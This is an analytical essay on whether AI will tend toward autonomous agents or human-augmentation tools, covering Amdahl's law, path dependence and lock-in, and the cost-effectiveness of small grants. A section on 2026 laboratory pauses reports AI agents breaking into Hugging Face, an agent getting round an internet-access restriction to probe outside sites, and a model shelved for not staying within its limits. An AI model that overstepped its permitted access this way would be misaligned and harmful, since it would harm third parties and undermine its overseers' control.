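Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, had worked out the argument in more detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose the flood-barrier paper takes ten hours, two of which are the official's own thinking. Even an infinitely fast tool could only reduce the total to two hours, making the work five times as fast. An agent that doesn't wait for the official has no such limit, so the better AI becomes, the more an office gains by removing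 the person.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and had the program check for blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. The players' main remaining job was to prepare openings.

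Branwen's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source. It can also give advice instead of acting, so he reasons that a good enough agent can always do at least as well as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* makes what it calls a somewhat weaker argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan will make full use of the most capable resource available, which is the AI itself. The tool would therefore recommend that it be turned into an agent. That seems plausible for a very capable planner with a broad goal, though the person could still reject the recommendation.

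The size of the potential economic gain also matters. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated two economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only raises the productivity of human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", it can replace them and be copied as needed. Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster and ended up about 3.6 times as large. To justify giving up that extra growth, Tool World would need other benefits, such as greater safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times today's annual output.

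The headline figures overstate the typical result because a minority of simulations with explosive growth pull up the average. The median gap in growth was 2.6 points, which, if steady, would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World after twenty years. Sytsma also acknowledges that much of the conclusion follows from the model's assumptions that human population growth limits Tool World and that Agent World has solved its safety problems. Even with these assumptions, Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

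The model is still useful for showing where the gains come from. The largest gains appeared once agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, while partial adoption brought much less. A firm deciding this year whether to let an agent finish one more task unsupervised therefore has a far smaller incentive than the totals for 2045 would lead one to expect.

Amdahl's law also measures only time. A high-frequency trading firm depends mostly on speed, so a human check could ruin it. A ministry planning a flood barrier to last for decades gains almost nothing by saving two hours, and it could lose a great deal if the agent picks the wrong flood estimate. For work like this, the official is worth including as long as they correct more errors than they add. Humans working with chess programs did so for years, though they no longer do.

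Branwen's point that an agent can act as a tool also supports the opposing view. If the most capable systems can also stop and advise, a buyer doesn't have to accept a weaker model to keep control of decisions. As Feng and colleagues argued, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

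Drago puts his hopes in what he calls a countermarket, in which people whose jobs are threatened pay for tools that keep them competitive. These people outnumber the firms buying automation, so the makers of these tools can learn faster from their customers. He says this works only while people still have incomes to spend, so he wants to start now. One part of his case is out of date. In 2025 he could cite descriptions of agents as "stumbling" and "slop", but less than a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

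### Three claims that need separate answers

The essay conflates three claims about AI. The first is that full automation will come eventually. The second is that nobody can change when it comes or what comes before it. The third is that if one funder, company or engineer stays out, someone else will do the same work at about the same time.

Even if full automation comes in 2040 whatever anyone does, small funders can still do useful work before then. A forecasting tool that reaches ministries in 2028 instead of 2031 gives them three more years of better forecasts, during which they may make decisions that are hard to reverse. A screening system for dangerous genetic material is useful if it is running before AI can help design a virus, even if the same AI later automates every job.

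The claim about schedule would rule this out, but Barnett and his co-authors don't hold to it consistently. They accept that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and they offer readers the choice of hastening automation. If people can hasten or delay a technology, its date isn't fixed. The order in which AI technologies arrive isn't fixed either, unless they all shift by the same amount.

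A small funder has to argue both that the schedule can change and that the funder itself isn't replaceable in its niche. Even if the schedule can change, perhaps only governments can change it, or another donor would have paid for the same tool. The funder doesn't have to show that it could stop, or even slow, the general move towards agents.

Some determinists accept this distinction. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described determinist, compares automation to the end of the British Empire. The colonies were all going to become independent, but how it happened mattered enormously. Millions of people were displaced in India, while Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully. *Human agency at stake* also accepts that automation is inevitable, but treats as open where and how fast people deploy it, and for whose benefit.

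In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit goes further and also questions whether the technologies are bound to arrive. He objects that the essay treats humanity's poor ability to coordinate as permanent. He argues that this ability could grow, and that a civilisation that acted more intentionally could choose which of the possible technologies to pursue. His objection is speculative, but it is relevant to augmentation tools because some of them are meant to help people coordinate. If those tools worked, they would weaken the essay's assumption that coordination will stay poor.

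### When someone else would have done the same

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Von Ohain's jet engine first ran about a month before Whittle's, so if either man had never worked on the problem, the first jet engine would have been delayed by no more than about a month.

Who invents something can affect more than when it is invented. Bell received the telephone patent and Gray did not, although both had filed on the same day. When two groups reach the same capability at the same time, it can still matter which of them controls it, what rules they attach to it and whether they share it.

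Replaceability also varies by niche. Aluminium, telephones and jet engines were valuable, and several people were already working on each. Laboratories now compete in the same way to build agents that write software, so one more grant for such an agent would probably change nothing. A funder is much harder to replace in a neglected niche, such as testing whether officials notice errors in AI-written briefings.

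Skilled people may be harder to replace than money. Drago cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to a single AI researcher, which it reportedly raised by another $500 million after he refused. Companies do not offer such sums to people they can easily replace. But the offer reflects only his value to one company, and the field as a whole might have advanced just as quickly if he had joined a rival. A small funder could have a large effect by drawing one such person into neglected work, but it could not match the salary.

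Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit if the outcome it wants is inevitable. The company could answer that engineers will bring that outcome about sooner, but this would mean that those engineers are not fully replaceable, and neither are engineers who choose to build something else.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable may help bring it about. Jedlička discusses Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief makes itself true. If enough customers think that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, engineers who are convinced that agents will win may all go to work on agents, and tools then lose partly because too few people build them. An essay that persuades them contributes a little to the outcome it predicts. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI, and most engineers have simpler reasons, such as pay,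 for working where they do.

A different objection is that small events decide the course of history. *Human agency at stake* replies to a colleague who argued that a few people at a few moments have most of the influence, so the paths of technology diverge instead of converging. The standard example is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. He was irreplaceable because he was on duty and had to decide within minutes.

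Cases like Petrov's show that individuals can matter a great deal, but they give a funder little guidance. People usually recognise such moments afterwards, and if small pushes can have huge effects, some of those effects will be bad. A grant-maker planning a three-year programme needs a reason to think that its own niche is at a turning point. In the historian Alex Roland's more practical metaphor, which Jedlička borrows, technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The inventor who opens the door may be easy to replace, while a ministry, regulator or early customer has a real choice about going through.

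### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the laboratories stopped work on their most valuable products several times. They would not have done this if competition had left them no choice.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

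On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company then announced a much broader pause on further training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

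These decisions count against the strictest version of the claim about schedule, because they show that a laboratory can stop for weeks, or withhold a nearly finished model, without a law forcing it to. They are much weaker evidence against the argument that market forces decide the outcome. Each of the OpenAI pauses followed an accident or a failed test, and a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because customers don't want an agent that attacks other companies and a second break-in could have led to lawsuits or new regulation.

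The pauses were also short, and rivals did not wait. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced its new Gemini model by the end of that month. The companies were trying to make agents safe enough to continue with, and none of them used the time to move from agents to augmentation tools.

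Other evidence from the same year points to strong competitive pressure. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. He would have less need for coordination if one company could slow down for long without losing much.

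A better test would be a long pause, with no accident before it, that a laboratory maintained while losing customers to its rivals. Even such a pause would only be a delay unless the laboratory also made a lasting change to the design of its agents. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because the company acted on internal tests, but it happened only days after a real incident.

If laboratories respond to the consequences of failure, a small nonprofit can influence them by investigating accidents and publishing what it finds, which makes those accidents more damaging to the laboratory responsible. It can do this without matching anyone's budget. The summer's events don't yet show this happening. The two outside investigators, Redwood and the nonprofit METR, published their reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI had announced its training pause. The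 published findings can't have caused that pause, though OpenAI may have expected scrutiny when it decided to stop.

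## Whether early choices lock a technology in

Barnett and his co-authors assume that the more productive technology will win out over its competitors, whatever happens along the way. That may be wrong if a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Early and sometimes accidental events can then decide the winner, which economists call path dependence. Lock-in is the point after which switching to a rival technology costs more than adopters will pay. If AI develops this way, a small funder could have a large effect early on and almost none later.

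### A race between two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), having first worked it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Some naturally prefer A and others B. Each adoption of a technology makes it worth more to both groups, because its makers improve it as people use it.

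Puffert's survey, *Path Dependence*, reproduces Arthur's numbers. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a person who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8, and the values are reversed for a person who prefers B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. A lead of 20 adoptions therefore cancels out a person's natural preference, which is worth 2.

While the lead is smaller than that, people follow their own preferences and the lead wanders up and down at random. Beyond 20, even people who would naturally prefer the other technology choose the leader, so the lead grows with every arrival. (At exactly 20 the two are equally good for them. The calculations below assume that they then choose the leader.)

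The chance of winning is the same as that of a gambler who bets one coin at a time until he is either 20 coins up or 20 down. Let L be the lead at which everyone follows, d the head start that a funder pays for, p the share of arrivals who prefer the funder's technology and q the share who prefer its rival. The chance that the funder's technology wins is

P = [1 − (q/p)^(L+d)] / [1 − (q/p)^(2L)]

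or, when preferences are evenly split,

P = (L + d) / 2L.

Suppose the funder sponsors five adoptions before anyone else arrives.

| Arrivals who prefer the funder's technology | Chance of winning with no sponsorship | Chance with five sponsored adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 45% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 55% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

An evenly matched contest takes 400 adoptions on average to settle, and paying for just over 1% of that number raises the chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points, which supports the case for small funders. But if 55% of arrivals prefer the rival, the same push adds about 3 points, and the rival wins about 95% of the time. The funder would have to sponsor 17 adoptions, nearly the full lead of 20 that decides the contest, to have a better than even chance. Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the model, and much depends on how evenly matched the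 technologies are. Someone who thinks agents are more useful than augmentation tools should expect small pushes to fail, even if early choices often lock technologies in.

Market size also matters. Five adoptions help because they are a quarter of the lead at which everyone follows the leader. If that lead were a million users, the equivalent push would be 250,000 users, which few grant-makers could pay for. A funder has a better chance where the benefits of adoption are local. Puffert describes research on farmers who control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals. This works only if their neighbours also stop spraying, because pesticide drifts between fields. Each district can therefore settle on its own method. Similarly, a dozen ministries that exchange forecasts might all settle on one tool, whatever the rest of the world uses.

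Timing matters most when the odds are against the funder's technology. If 45% of arrivals prefer it but it is 10 adoptions ahead by chance, five sponsored adoptions raise its chance of winning from about 13% to about 37%. Arthur similarly advised governments in 1983 to tilt the process at the outset, especially if events were already close to locking in the technology they wanted. Once the rival has won, its lead grows by one with each arrival. After another hundred arrivals, the funder would have to sponsor about a hundred adoptions before people would follow their own preferences again.

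Early choices don't lock in every technology. Arthur noted that if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. His model also leaves out companies that own a technology and promote it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of a better product could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert replied that people seldom know early on which product will turn out better. Both points apply to AI, but ownership makes it harder for a small funder to influence the outcome, because the companies selling agents can afford to give away far more early use than any philanthropy can, whether or not agents are the better technology.

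### Typewriters

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists still dispute it. In the 1980s the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard through an accident of timing. The layout was partly designed to stop an early typewriter's keys from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Few typists ever adopted the Dvorak layout, which was introduced in the 1930s.

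Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was much better than QWERTY came from dubious experiments. Arthur had repeated a report that Dvorak was 35% faster, but the studies Liebowitz and Margolis preferred found an advantage of 2% to 6%. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. If the advantage is 10% or less, retraining everyone would probably cost more than it saved.

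Puffert thinks they were right about the cost of switching but didn't answer David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that typewriter makers could have taught customers to type on other layouts, but gave no evidence that makers did so in the years that mattered. So early events may well have determined which keyboard won, though at a low economic cost. If David is right, the organisations that tipped the market were schools and publishers of manuals, which needed far less money than the manufacturers. This should encourage niche builders, although the schools weren't trying to steer the industry and probably didn't know they were.

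### Reactors

Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down the neutrons, came to dominate nuclear power because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. According to the BBC's *Fukushima* (2011), more than 100 reactor ideas existed when the United Nations held its first conference on peaceful atomic power in 1955. Admiral Hyman Rickover had chosen light water because a submarine needs a compact reactor without explosive materials such as hot sodium. Light water was the design that already worked when Washington wanted a civilian power station quickly to show that it was ahead of the Soviet Union.

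The lead then grew much as it does in Arthur's model. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. General Electric and Westinghouse offered power stations at fixed prices, often far below cost, and American subsidies in Europe covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States. Cowan cites an estimate that finishing the first plant made later ones 12% cheaper, and finishing the second saved another 4%.

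It is less clear that the wrong reactor won. Many engineers in the 1950s expected gas-cooled designs to be more efficient, and some still think they are safer. But when an engineer compared cost studies in 1954, a light-water design produced the cheapest electricity. He thought even the gap between the cheapest and most expensive designs might be within the margin of error. Britain built advanced gas-cooled reactors instead. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* recalls that the economist David Henderson considered this one of the British government's biggest policy errors, but Cowan noted that these reactors had performed very well since the mid-1980s. He later told the BBC that light water probably looks good today because engineers have so much experience with it, and that nobody can easily document what the world would be like if they had chosen differently in 1955.

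In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, the chemist Cheryl Rofer (2015) points to a later cause. She was working at Los Alamos in the late 1960s when the laboratory suddenly dissolved its reactor division, and she identifies Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, as the key figure in that upheaval. If officials were still shutting down alternatives more than ten years after the first nuclear submarine, the early head start can't be the whole explanation.

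The reactor story is also less encouraging for small funders than it first appears, because the early push came from a navy, a superpower's foreign policy and two of the world's largest manufacturers. Even with that support for light water, France kept building gas-cooled reactors until the 1970s, Britain didn't choose light water until 1980, and Canada still makes heavy-water reactors.

### Steering before anyone knows where to go

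In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that both cases illustrate. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and other technologies depend on it that change is slow and expensive. In 1955 governments could have backed almost any reactor but had little evidence to choose by, and by 1980, when they had plenty, utilities had already built the plants.

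In the simulations in Cowan's doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (1987), the more a technology improved through use, the sooner the market locked in to one technology and the more likely that technology was to be inferior. AI developers learn quickly from how people use their products, so by this reasoning there may be little time to steer AI usefully.

Collingridge recommended favoring choices that people can reverse and keeping alternatives available. A funder following this advice would pay for enough work on augmentation tools that ministries and companies could still switch to them if agents disappointed. This is cheaper than trying to win the market and requires less foresight, because the funder would not need to know whether the tools are better than agents. But as Arthur warned, most unexplored alternatives would fail, and somebody has to pay for exploring them.

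*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) summarises a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would gain from keeping an alternative going. This happens because whoever preserves the alternative can't capture most of the benefit. Philanthropy is therefore well suited to preserving alternatives, at least when it can afford to.

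### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Whether a funder can ever stop paying people to adopt a technology depends partly on how quickly it improves with adoption. In a second example from Arthur's 1989 article, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. Without a subsidy, everyone chooses A, although B would be worth more if both had the same number of users and that number were above thirty. If no one had yet adopted A, a funder could stop after sponsoring 21 adoptions of B, because the next person would choose B unaided. If 50 people had already adopted A, the funder would need to sponsor 37.

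Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous studied a similar problem for whole economies in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, researchers work on either clean or dirty technologies, depending on which they expect to be more profitable. If the two are substitutes and the dirty technology starts out ahead, it has the larger market and attracts most of the research, which puts it further ahead. A carbon tax combined with a subsidy for clean research can move researchers to clean technologies.

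If clean energy is a close enough substitute for dirty energy, the government can eventually withdraw its support, because clean technology becomes more advanced than dirty technology and researchers keep working on it for profit. If it is a weaker substitute, economic growth keeps raising the use of dirty energy too, and the government has to intervene permanently to prevent an environmental disaster. In either case, waiting costs more because clean technology falls further behind.

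For AI, whether a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect therefore depends on how readily buyers would take an augmentation tool instead of an agent. If they would not, as with a flood-barrier paper that nobody has time to work on, the effect might not last. But the two can also be complements. A ministry that receives hundreds of agent-written papers may want a tool that shows which assumptions each recommendation depends on. Progress in one product then makes the other more valuable, and research tends to move towards whichever is behind. A funder in that situation only has to get the checking tool ready before ministries notice that they need it. Nobody seems to have measured which of these cases is more common.

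Acemoglu believes that AI research is already tilted toward automation. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), he and Pascual Restrepo argued that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into creating new tasks for them. They blamed the business models of large technology companies, a research culture that prizes matching human performance, and taxes. With Andrea Manera, they estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after its 2017 tax reform. At those rates, an employer can save money by automating a job even if the machine is no better than a worker and no cheaper before tax.

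Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task often augments somebody else. Satellite navigation automated the street knowledge that London taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, which let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. A funder who rejected every project that automates something would have rejected satellite navigation. Their argument is a good objection to judging a system by whether it replaces a human skill, but it has less force against the definition of augmentation used here, which depends on whether a person still makes the decision.

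The tax argument is easier to defend, but it doesn't describe lock-in, because a legislature could change the rates next year and companies' incentives would change immediately. If taxes are a large part of the tilt toward automation, funding research on tax reform might do more for augmentation than funding another tool.

### What the hardware chose

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available machines and software. Her main example is deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Researchers had many of its key ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and could use graphics chips designed for video games. According to Klinger and colleagues, success then attracted investment, which paid for more data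 and computers and made deep learning still harder to challenge.

The paper looked for signs of this in a large collection of AI preprints, using software to sort them by topic. The variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Preprints with authors from private companies covered a narrower range than academic ones and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs large amounts of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, the ethics of AI and uses such as health. According to the paper, the AI boom has pushed aside several research traditions, including intelligence augmentation, that many researchers think could help with deep learning's weaknesses.

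This is evidence that research became concentrated, but the concentration may not be a mistake. Researchers also gather around a method because it works, and deep learning has improved enormously since the study came out in January 2022. The hardware lottery also doesn't decide between agents and augmentation tools, because both can run on the same model and the same chips. A small builder of tools benefits from the laboratories' investment every time it uses one of their models. People who wanted to build AI in a completely different way were put at a much greater disadvantage by the hardware lottery.

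### How people use the same model

Usage data are a better guide to whether people are settling on automation. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models, classifies a conversation as automation if the user mostly hands over a task, and as augmentation if the user works through it with the model, learns from it or has it check their work. In the first report, from February 2025, augmentation led by 57% to 43%. In September 2025, automation was slightly ahead, by 49% to 47%, with the rest unclassified. In the January 2026 report, based on conversations from November 2025, augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%.

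In Arthur's model, a technology that has locked in doesn't lose its lead a few months later, so the chatbot figures look more like those of a market in which people still choose task by task. But among businesses that build Claude into their own software, the September 2025 report classed 77% of use as automation. That automation would also be harder to reverse, because a company that has removed a person from a process has to redesign the process to bring one back.

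These figures have serious limits as a measure of the direction of AI. They cover only one company's models, and a one-minute conversation counts the same as one that replaces a day's work. Asking Claude to reformat a table counts as automation even though the user hands over no decision, and relying too much on Claude's advice can count as augmentation. The data are also from November 2025, before the agents of 2026, which can work alone for much longer, so the current split could be different.

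### What is still open in late 2026

The basic technology looks settled for the next few years. Deep learning, large general models and the data centres that run them have a lead that no philanthropy could overcome. A funder who wanted a different foundation for AI would be working on something that might matter decades from now. It is also too late to prevent autonomous agents from becoming a major product.

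Software development is probably the kind of work closest to lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how companies are beginning to write specifications, tests and engineering rules for AI agents to act on. Schieferdecker expects this to create new path dependencies, because control over software will increasingly depend on control over the AI systems that produce it. Programmers may still choose how closely to supervise their agents, but a company that has organised its code and staff around them is unlikely to go back to working without them.

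Interfaces are less locked in. A laboratory can use an ordinary software update to change when its agent stops to consult the user, and a customer can often try a competitor's product the same day. Early leads in digital markets are also less secure than the theory might suggest. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of a company getting ahead and locking in a market. But Facebook and Google both entered late and overtook rivals that already had large leads. Switching will become harder as assistants store more of a user's history and connect to more of an employer's systems, so a funder who cares about interfaces has a reason to act soon.

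Some technical standards have already spread. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and software, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. Agents and augmentation tools can both use it, so it doesn't favour either. There is more room to influence how an AI system records its sources, displays its uncertainty or passes a decision back to a person. A small group could write a standard like that, although it would need larger companies to use it. The videocassette market offers a possible strategy. Puffert reports that JVC shared its VHS system with several major competitors while Sony promoted Betamax without major partners, and this was one reason VHS took an early lead. A nonprofit can share even more freely, because it has no sales to protect. (Benchmarks can become entrenched in a similar way.)

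Institutional habits may be the best opportunity, since many ministries, courts and hospitals are still working out their rules for using AI. Old rules can keep a bad technology in place for decades. British railways used small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%, according to research that Puffert cites. The collieries owned many of the small wagons, and regulations made the railways either carry them or pay compensation. The railways replaced the wagons only after the government nationalised both industries.

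Early rules can protect a good practice in the same way. Suppose a ministry requires every submission to name the assumption its recommendation depends on and the official who checked it. Companies that want the ministry's business would have to build products that help officials do this, and an agent that just delivers a finished text would not qualify. A small organisation could draft such a rule and test it with one department for much less than it costs to develop a product. The ministry could also easily withdraw the rule if it wasted officials' time, as long as it hadn't yet trained its staff and bought its software around the rule.

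## Whether a useful tool can be brought forward by months

A small funder can be useful without locking anything in. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* makes the more modest claim that a small group can get certain AI tools into use sooner than the market would. "Existential security" means safety from catastrophes that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

The argument has four premises: some AI applications reduce these risks, the market supplies them late, a small group can shorten the delay, and getting them even slightly sooner matters while AI is improving quickly. All four have to hold for the same tool.

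Many proposed tools could plausibly be useful. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19, including software that shows how reliable someone's past statements on a topic were, and monitoring systems that let a country prove it is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets. Forethought also warns that better coordination could help a small clique hold on to power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a 2025 guide from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that most harmful decisions come from confusion or failed coordination, not malice. That may be true on average, but a funder has to judge the particular tool, such as an automated negotiator that only one side can afford.

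### How late the market is

Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. It concedes that for fashionable or obviously profitable tools the gain may be "only a few months or weeks". It thinks the gain could be larger, from many months to years, for tools that earn little, are hard to envision or face some other obstacle. Vaintrob cites government officials as users who won't spend much on technology. According to 80,000 Hours, financial traders may pay for better forecasting tools, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things.

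A tool with a public purpose won't necessarily face a long delay, though. Companies negotiating a merger would pay for an automated negotiator, and diplomats might then need only a modified version. The delay that matters to a funder would be the time needed to modify the product, which could be short.

The evidence of a delay is weak. Forethought reasons that AI attracts money and talent because there are more good opportunities than people taking them. Vaintrob recalls that 80% or 90% of the start-ups in a recent intake at the incubator Y Combinator worked on AI. But more founders also fill gaps faster. 80,000 Hours cites mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s. The comparison is weak because the disease was new, and the vaccines took about a year once it appeared.

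According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, the main obstacle to tools that help people find out what is true had been model quality two years earlier. Now many such tools could probably run on existing models, and the bigger obstacle is a lack of serious effort to build them. Forethought is "pretty confident" that developers could already have built several very useful ones. If so, the market has already been slow to build them. A sceptic could answer that nobody has built them because few people would use them, and only a finished tool with users would settle that.

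### The price of a month

The gain to expect from a grant is

expected months gained = chance of success × months until the next team delivers.

Suppose a $2 million grant gives a team a 30% chance of building a forecasting assistant for ministries, and the next team would deliver its own six months later. The grant brings the tool forward by an expected 1.8 months, at a cost of about $1.1 million per month. If the next team is only three weeks behind, the expected gain falls to about six days and the cost rises to $9.7 million per month.

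| Hypothetical $2 million grant | Chance of success | Gap until someone else delivers | Expected gain | Cost per month gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting assistant for ministries | 30% | 6 months | 1.8 months | $1.1 million |
| The same, with a rival close behind | 30% | 3 weeks | 6 days | $9.7 million |
| Easy tool in a popular field | 80% | 3 weeks | 17 days | $3.6 million |
| Difficult tool in a neglected field | 10% | 24 months | 2.4 months | $0.8 million |
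| Forecasting assistant that a new general model replaces | 30% | 2 months | 0.6 months | $3.3 million |

These inputs are invented. Forethought gives no success rates or measured gaps, and nobody seems to have collected any. The difficult, neglected tool looks like it has the lowest cost per month gained, but a small chance of success is hard to estimate. If the true chance is 2% instead of 10%, each month gained costs $4.2 million.

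The calculation also assumes that the grant doesn't affect the rival. If the rival hears about it and delays its start by a month, the tool arrives a month later whenever the funded team fails. With a 70% chance of failure, the expected gain drops from 1.8 months to 1.1. Forethought recognises that the market may adjust to a funder's investment, but suggests this could take a year or two, long enough for a temporary gain to be useful.

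Whether $1.1 million is a good price depends on what the tool does in a month. If ten ministries each used it for two large decisions a month, it would have to save about $55,000 per decision to pay for itself. That seems possible for a decision like whether to build a flood barrier. If a rival were three weeks behind, the tool would have to save about $480,000 per decision.

Supporters disagree about how many people should work on this. Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk, and later perhaps more than half, should focus on speeding up such applications. 80,000 Hours draws heavily on Forethought's paper but would start with a few hundred people, because it expects some projects to achieve very little and some to do harm.

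### Collecting data early

Forethought looks at data, the software around a model, computing power and the barriers that keep people from using a finished tool. It does not try to speed up basic learning algorithms, because these are usually too general to favour one application over another.

One of its suggestions for data is to collect records of past mistakes, which developers could use to train tools that help people avoid new ones. A ministry might gather a hundred old submissions and note the assumptions in each and what happened afterwards. Forecasting systems need questions whose answers weren't in the model's training data, and such questions are harder to find. Vaintrob proposes dated records of obscure events, such as developments in a tiny city that nobody else tracks. In 2026, Forethought also suggested training models only on text from before a chosen date, so researchers could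 test them on later events.

Some data takes time to collect, however much AI labour is available. Recording how a group of forecasters changes its mind over a year takes a year, so a rival who starts later can't catch up by buying more computers. A funder that publishes the data gives up its own team's lead but lets every team finish sooner, which is better if the aim is to have the tool early. The gain is smaller where organisations already keep their drafts and minutes, because they mainly need to agree to share them, which could happen quickly once someone has a use for them.

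Developers also need a way to grade a system's answers. Automatic grading lets a system practice quickly, as when the Go program AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, and a published benchmark can give developers a target. Forecasts are fairly easy to grade because the outcomes eventually become known. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation has made a concept clearer or merely satisfied the reader. A system trained on readers' approval might learn to persuade them rather than help them understand.

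Better data and grading could speed up dangerous AI too. Forethought acknowledges that training a system for one measured task sometimes improves its other abilities, and 80,000 Hours worries that excellent forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, including planning against humans. The money alone should have only a tiny effect. If investors put $200 billion into AI companies in half a year, and progress is proportional to spending, another $2 million would bring that half-year's progress forward by less than three minutes.

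A technique that helps automate AI research could have a much larger effect than funders would expect from its cost, but they can avoid much of that problem by choosing a different tool. 80,000 Hours considers fact-checkers much safer to build than tools for strategic planning or persuasion.

### When the next model does the job

In the flood-barrier tool, the scaffolding (the software around the model) might prompt the model to find every estimate of the flood risk, list what each leaves out and recalculate the costs for each one. As Vaintrob remembered it, a 2023 paper by the research group Epoch AI found that scaffolding, better prompts and extra training for particular tasks could improve a model by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in its initial training. If that computing power grew fourfold a year, the improvement would equal 14 months to two and a half years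 of growth. The improvement is probably smaller now because the laboratories do much of this work themselves.

Scaffolding is also the easiest kind of work for a new model to make obsolete. Forethought's example is machine translation, where deep learning replaced earlier generations of software. Vaintrob compares some current work to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way. The next general model therefore counts as another team when calculating the months gained. If it can do the forecasting assistant's job two months after the assistant comes out, the gain is only two months, even if the nearest specialist rival is six months behind.

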